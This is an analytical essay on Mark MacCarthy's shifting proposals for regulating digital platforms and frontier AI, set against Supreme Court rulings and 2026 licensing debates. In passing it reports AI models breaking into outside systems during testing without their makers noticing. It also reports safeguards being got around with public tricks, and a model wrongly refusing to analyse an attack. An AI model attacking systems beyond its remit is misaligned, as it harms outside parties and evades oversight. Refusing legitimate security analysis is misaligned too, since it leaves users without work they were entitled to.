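Congress could make a one-party commission less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a quorum or more than a simple majority. If MacCarthy's five-member agency needed four votes to adopt a rule, the three members of the president's party would have to persuade someone from the other side. A president who fired both opposition members could not use the agency to make new rules. But a president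 who wanted to protect the companies could fire the same two members to stop the agency from adopting any.

The president can now dismiss the leaders of the FTC as well as the Justice Department, so neither is a dependable backup when the White House opposes enforcement. This strengthens the argument for shared enforcement, especially by the states, whose attorneys general do not answer to the president. But the FTC may try to limit what states do. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, describes a policy statement issued days after the ruling, in which the agency suggested that its consumer protection powers could override some state AI laws. The FTC acknowledged that its statute does not expressly say so. Branch sees this as an early sign that the agency is aligning itself with the White House, but allows that it may reflect only the current administration.

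For MacCarthy, the FTC is therefore a less attractive starting point than it was in 2023. He thinks the ruling also endangers the agreement that lets companies send personal data from Europe to the United States, because the EU requires its privacy regulators to be independent and expects the same of other countries. A separate agency would add expertise, but it would be no more independent in law, so it would not solve this problem.

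Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, described the danger of political pressure in a separate opinion. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman objected to a late-night host's remarks and suggested that broadcasters would face further action from the agency if they did nothing. This happened nine months before *Slaughter*, and the timing supports MacCarthy's view that formal independence had not kept politics out. The episode also shows a risk in his own proposal, because a president unhappy with a company's moderation could use the new agency's other powers to threaten it over its app store, advertising or use of data. Tight legal limits on what the regulator may demand would offer more protection than dividing those powers among three agencies, which would help little now that the president can fire the leaders of all three.

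### How much the courts would let it decide

MacCarthy's regulator would have to interpret broad terms, such as a company's "legitimate interest" in using personal data. From 1984 to 2024, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, even if they preferred another. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, although they may consider the agency's reasoning.

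Suppose the regulator decided that a social network has no legitimate interest in using private messages to personalise its feed. To overturn that decision under *Chevron*, the company would have had to show that the regulator's reading of the law was unreasonable, but now it only has to persuade a judge that another reading is better.

Congress can limit the damage by explicitly giving the agency power to define terms or fill in details, which *Loper Bright* still allows. Courts would then check that the agency stays within its authority and acts reasonably. The regulator would also keep some leeway on technical facts, such as whether two messaging services can exchange encrypted messages safely. But a vague law would leave many decisions to the generalist judges MacCarthy wanted to rely on less.

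A very broad grant of power can be challenged under the non-delegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give away its power to make laws. Courts have usually required only that Congress give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to meet, and in 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a non-delegation challenge to an FCC programme that subsidises phone and internet service. In *Slaughter*, however, Gorsuch urged the Court to apply the doctrine more strictly, because the president now controls the powers that Congress gave to independent agencies. No other justice joined his opinion.

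He also wanted courts to apply the major questions doctrine firmly. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress for any extraordinary power. MacCarthy's plan is stronger here than an attempt by the FTC to regulate social media under its old authority over "unfair" practices, because a new law that named the industries and set out their duties would supply the permission. His provision for extending the list is more vulnerable, because letting the agency choose new industries with little guidance from Congress would invite a legal challenge. A specific test in the law, based for example on the number of users and how much other businesses depend on the service, would be easier to defend.

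The courts have also limited how agencies punish companies. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud through its own judges, because the accused had a right to a jury. Gambhir had argued that a digital regulator would need injunctions and financial penalties to be effective. The regulator could still have both, but it would have to sue in federal court for penalties like those in *Jarkesy*, and would lose some of the speed MacCarthy hoped to gain over antitrust cases.

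## How MacCarthy would regulate AI, from 2020 to 2026

The digital regulator MacCarthy proposed would control how social networks, search engines and the other core digital industries use AI. Other agencies would do the same in their own fields, so the digital regulator would have little to do with most AI. In 2023 MacCarthy opposed regulating the models themselves, but by July 2026 he wanted every frontier model, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at the time, to need a federal licence.

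### Rules for each use

MacCarthy's early view appears in Brookings' *AI needs more regulation, not less*, which Justicia (2020) credits to him. He agreed with the first Trump administration that each agency should write rules for AI in its own field. He reasoned that AI is a collection of statistical techniques used throughout the economy, so a federal AI commission would impose the same rules on very different activities. But he objected to the White House treating regulation mainly as an obstacle to innovation.

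His counterexample came from the payment card industry, where he had worked. In the early 1970s, card companies often made customers pay for fraudulent charges. Congress limited customers' liability in 1974, which left the payment networks with the losses, so they built one of the first commercial neural networks to spot unusual spending. The example shows that a rule can push an industry to innovate. It is weaker support for acting before harm occurs, because customers were already paying for fraud when Congress passed the limit.

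MacCarthy wanted a national law on AI hiring software. Companies were selling programs that scored video interviews, but they had not shown that the scores predicted job performance or checked whether they disadvantaged particular groups. Employers could reject people based on these scores without explaining why.

MacCarthy kept to this approach after ChatGPT appeared. In *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (MacCarthy 2023), he wanted the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to apply fair lending law to AI credit decisions and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to apply anti-discrimination law to AI hiring. He also wanted Congress to give such agencies new powers, similar to those his Brookings colleague Alex Engler had suggested.

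Under the plan in Engler's *Proposing the CASC* (2023), an agency could set binding standards for a type of algorithm, for instance on accuracy and discrimination, and demand data, code and models from companies. The agency would first have to show that the algorithm could harm people's access to health care, economic opportunity or essential services, that it affected a large number of people or a large share of a particular group, and that it operated in a field the agency already regulated. The standards would bind the firms that sell the software as well as the employers and lenders that use it. Engler admitted that writing such rules could take years. He thought updating every civil rights and consumer protection law would be better, but doubted that Congress would do it.

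No agency existed to deal with some harms, such as privacy violations and political disinformation. MacCarthy wanted Congress to pass the missing laws and let the digital regulator apply them to AI in its five industries. His examples in May 2023 included merchants' use of pricing algorithms to collude on an online marketplace, and AI-generated posts on social networks, which the networks would have to cover in their risk assessments.

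### The case for a separate AI agency

Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, thought this approach left too much out. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, he agreed with the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, that existing laws apply to AI. But he pointed out that Congress wrote them for an industrial economy. The FTC's main statute dates from 1914. Wheeler argued that separate decisions by separate agencies do not amount to a national policy, and he wanted one specialised body to set and enforce codes of conduct for AI companies.

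The economist Anton Korinek had made a more limited proposal in 2021, in Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*. His AI Control Council would only advise agencies on matters they were already responsible for, such as the road safety agency after a driverless car crash. It would take charge when AI affected a new field or several fields at once. He imagined a social network that showed gloomy posts to stockbrokers and profited from the effect on share prices, a scheme that existing rules on market manipulation did not cover.

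The Center for Data Innovation rejected both a national AI regulator and licences for AI companies. It argued that one agency for all AI would make no more sense than one agency for all human decisions, because harm in consumer finance is very different from harm in health care. This is a good objection to an agency that would replace the existing ones, but Korinek's council would leave them in place.

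In May 2023 MacCarthy took no side on whether Congress should create an AI agency, but he insisted that the digital regulator should not be that agency. Overseeing general-purpose models would take great skill in machine learning but little knowledge of any particular business, whereas the digital regulator would need to know its five industries well. By October he favoured new powers for existing agencies over a new AI regulator, and wrote that regulating the models was not the answer to the remaining harms. Licensing was already under discussion. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI openly supported it in 2023.

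Just Security's reviewer of his book found his reasons for excluding AI makers "difficult to follow". The division of expertise makes sense, but the boundary is hard to draw. A chatbot that answers questions from the web does much the same thing as a search engine, yet the digital regulator would oversee Google's AI answers and perhaps not ChatGPT's. MacCarthy blurred the boundary himself when he wrote that the regulator could make companies show a legal basis for taking training data from online services. He compared this to the Italian privacy authority's decision to bar ChatGPT until OpenAI made changes, but that decision regulated an AI maker.

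### Voluntary tests and remote dangers

By March 2025, MacCarthy had changed his mind about models. In Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), he accepted that some risks had to be managed in the model itself, including help with biological or chemical weapons, persuasive disinformation and cyberattacks. He wanted Congress to make the AI Safety Institute permanent. The Commerce Department had set it up in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency.

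Testing would be voluntary. NIST had run voluntary tests of facial recognition software since 2017 and ranked the products by accuracy, which helped buyers compare them. It had also begun testing language models before release. In November 2024 it reported that publicly known tricks could get around the safeguards on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

He did not want the institute to worry about AI escaping human control and destroying humanity, a fear he called "science fantasy". He was more careful that July, in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). He conceded that a generally intelligent system could be extremely dangerous if its developers specified its goals badly, and that they would have to solve this problem before building one. But he thought such systems were a long way off. Larger training runs seemed to be producing smaller gains, and 76% of 475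 researchers in one survey doubted that scaling up existing methods would lead to general intelligence.

He also thought superintelligence would require AI systems to improve themselves, and saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to matching even an ordinary human technician at AI research. That judgement is now badly out of date. METR, which evaluates AI, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

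METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that agents score substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. The evidence that AI can do a technician's work is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can direct a research programme, but MacCarthy's threshold was a technician's work. METR's results have removed much of his reason for concluding that there was "plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe.

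### Licences and audits

In July 2026 MacCarthy dropped the idea that testing should be voluntary. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, he and David Beier, a managing director at the investment firm Bay City Capital, proposed that every frontier model need a licence from a government body designated by Congress (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026). NIST or a similar agency would set the standards, with advice from industry, academics and civil society. An approved independent auditor would test each model against them, and the company would submit the results. Serious breaches could lead to civil or criminal penalties.

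An audit would count as approved after a fixed period. This rule is based on the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, under which companies planning a large merger notify the government and may go ahead after a waiting period unless it steps in. The deadline would stop officials from blocking an AI model by doing nothing. It would also let a dangerous model through if the agency lacked the staff to read the audit in time, so the length of the period matters a great deal, but Beier and MacCarthy do not specify it.

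The standards would at first cover only cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of control. They leave out disinformation, which was on MacCarthy's list in 2025. A licence that depended on a model's political output would in any case face First Amendment problems. The inclusion of loss of control is more surprising, given what he had written 16 months earlier. Beier and MacCarthy define it as harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight, which is a much lower threshold than human extinction. He could want auditors to check for loss of control in this sense and still think superintelligence is remote.

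Recent incidents had made the danger more concrete. Soon afterwards, MacCarthy described in Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* how an OpenAI model broke into the website Hugging Face during testing and how Anthropic's models attacked the systems of three organisations. Neither company noticed at the time. These cases are his best evidence that voluntary safeguards are not enough, but the licensing plan might not cover them either. Beier and MacCarthy would apply the law to whoever provides a model to the public. If the duty began only at public release, it would not cover harm a model caused during testing.

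The other reason for the change was that the government had started to restrict models without a law. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing and, according to the Hoover Institution, expressly ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. Yet the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) records that within weeks the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI was limiting GPT 5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Both companies eventually got approval for wide release after negotiating with agencies that sometimes disagreed with each other, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). In August the administration reportedly completed another framework but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The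 Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Beier and MacCarthy want Congress to replace this with public rules and to limit the export control powers that the administration used against Anthropic. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that the government could use any system of approval before release to punish companies it dislikes. Outside auditors, written standards and a deadline would make such punishment harder. But the president would probably control the licensing body as well, since the Supreme Court has ended job protection for the leaders of most such agencies. Beier and MacCarthy also do not explain how a company could appeal a refusal.

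Much of their plan follows the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would require outside checks of the most powerful models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, would run a network of approved auditors. CAISI would also work with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts to decide how much risk is acceptable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers a simpler alternative in which CAISI does the vetting itself.

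Beier and MacCarthy object to the draft treating developers and deployers of AI separately, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are both. They also want narrower preemption, meaning that federal law would displace less state law. Federal law would take over completely on biological weapons and cybersecurity, and states would keep their laws on consumer protection, privacy and liability for injuries. Loss of control is not among the areas where federal law would take over, so a state such as Illinois, which already requires yearly outside audits of large models, might continue to require audits for that risk even though the federal licence also covers it.

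### One model in three places

An employer could use a frontier model to rank job applicants, a social network could use the same model to recommend posts, and the company that made it could offer it to the public as a chatbot.

Under MacCarthy's 2023 plan, the EEOC would check whether the rankings discriminated, and an agency with the powers Engler proposed could demand the model and its data. The digital regulator would make the social network assess and reduce the risks of its recommendations. No agency would be specifically responsible for the chatbot. The FTC could sue if the chatbot's maker deceived users, and the digital regulator might ask where the training data came from. But no agency could make the maker check before release whether the chatbot would help someone build a biological weapon.

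The 2026 plan fills that gap. An auditor would test the model for the three risks, and the maker would need a licence to offer it. The EEOC would still handle the hiring case, since an employer could break discrimination law while using a licensed model. In 2026 MacCarthy was also still arguing for a digital regulator, which would remain responsible for the social network. The licence therefore adds to sectoral regulation without replacing it. The Center for Data Innovation's point about industry knowledge applies less to the licence, because the three risks don't belong to any single industry.

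A licensing body separate from the digital regulator is consistent with MacCarthy's May 2023 view, which allowed for an AI agency. But mandatory licences are a clear change from October 2023, when he opposed regulating models, and from March 2025, when he wanted voluntary tests.

The FTC has meanwhile shown that existing law can reach AI makers directly. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead it to change how it designs its models.

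This supports MacCarthy's claim in 2023 that AI was never free of regulation. But the FTC is relying on its power over unfair and deceptive practices, and it began after the products were on the market. To act on a safety failure, it would have to connect the failure to a misleading promise or an injury to consumers. This power is poorly suited to a model that breaks into another company's computers, and it gives the agency no general authority to require tests before release.

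### Which models would need a licence

Beier and MacCarthy reject the usual definition of a frontier model, which is based on the amount of computing used to train it. They call the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order arbitrary because they don't measure risk. In March 2025, MacCarthy had given the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The earlier GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. A threshold high enough to exempt small developers could miss a cheap but capable model.

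Beier and MacCarthy do not offer a replacement. They define a "material" risk as one that could, for example, disrupt human health or financial markets or be hard to correct. This definition helps determine what auditors should look for, but a company also has to know whether its model needs an audit.

Congress could define the frontier by what models can do, but someone has to test a model to find out, and the results may not separate old models from new ones neatly. AEI's *America is improvising its way through AI governance* gives the example of a vulnerability that was also present in weaker models, which had been publicly available since October 2025.

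*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Companies would know in advance whether the law applied to them, and the law could cover models still in testing. But a small company could train a dangerous model and escape the law. Korinek's council would have chosen which systems to cover based on factors including their size, computing power and how many people they reach.

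A short, cheap screening test for the three risks would fit Beier and MacCarthy's plan best. Any developer whose model exceeded a set level of capability would then need the full audit. Congress would have to explicitly authorise the agency to set and update that level, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a vague law.

### Chinese and open models

Such a test would apply to foreign models too. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable American models. Moonshot then published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone could download and run it. American officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on output from Anthropic's Fable 5 and suggested ways to restrict Chinese models. Moonshot denied the accusation.

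In Just Security, MacCarthy argued that Chinese and American models should face the same safety tests and be allowed on the market if they passed. A company that suspected theft could complain to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. He also cited the break-in at Hugging Face as a practical reason to keep Chinese models available. An American model refused to analyse the attack because it misclassified the request as hacking, and the company used a Chinese open model instead.

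China would have little basis for calling the tests unfair, since it requires its own review of models before public release. More than 700 models had completed that review by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare. The Chinese review includes strict controls on political content, so it is better evidence that screening many models is feasible than that screening makes them safe. MacCarthy would ultimately prefer that a neutral international body do the testing, and suggested inviting China to help design it.

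Open models are harder to fit into MacCarthy's scheme. He wants regulators to be able to withdraw a model if later tests reveal a flaw. They could order American cloud companies to stop hosting Moonshot's Kimi K3, but they could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Testing open models before release would therefore matter far more than testing them afterwards. But Moonshot can publish its weights from China without an American licence.
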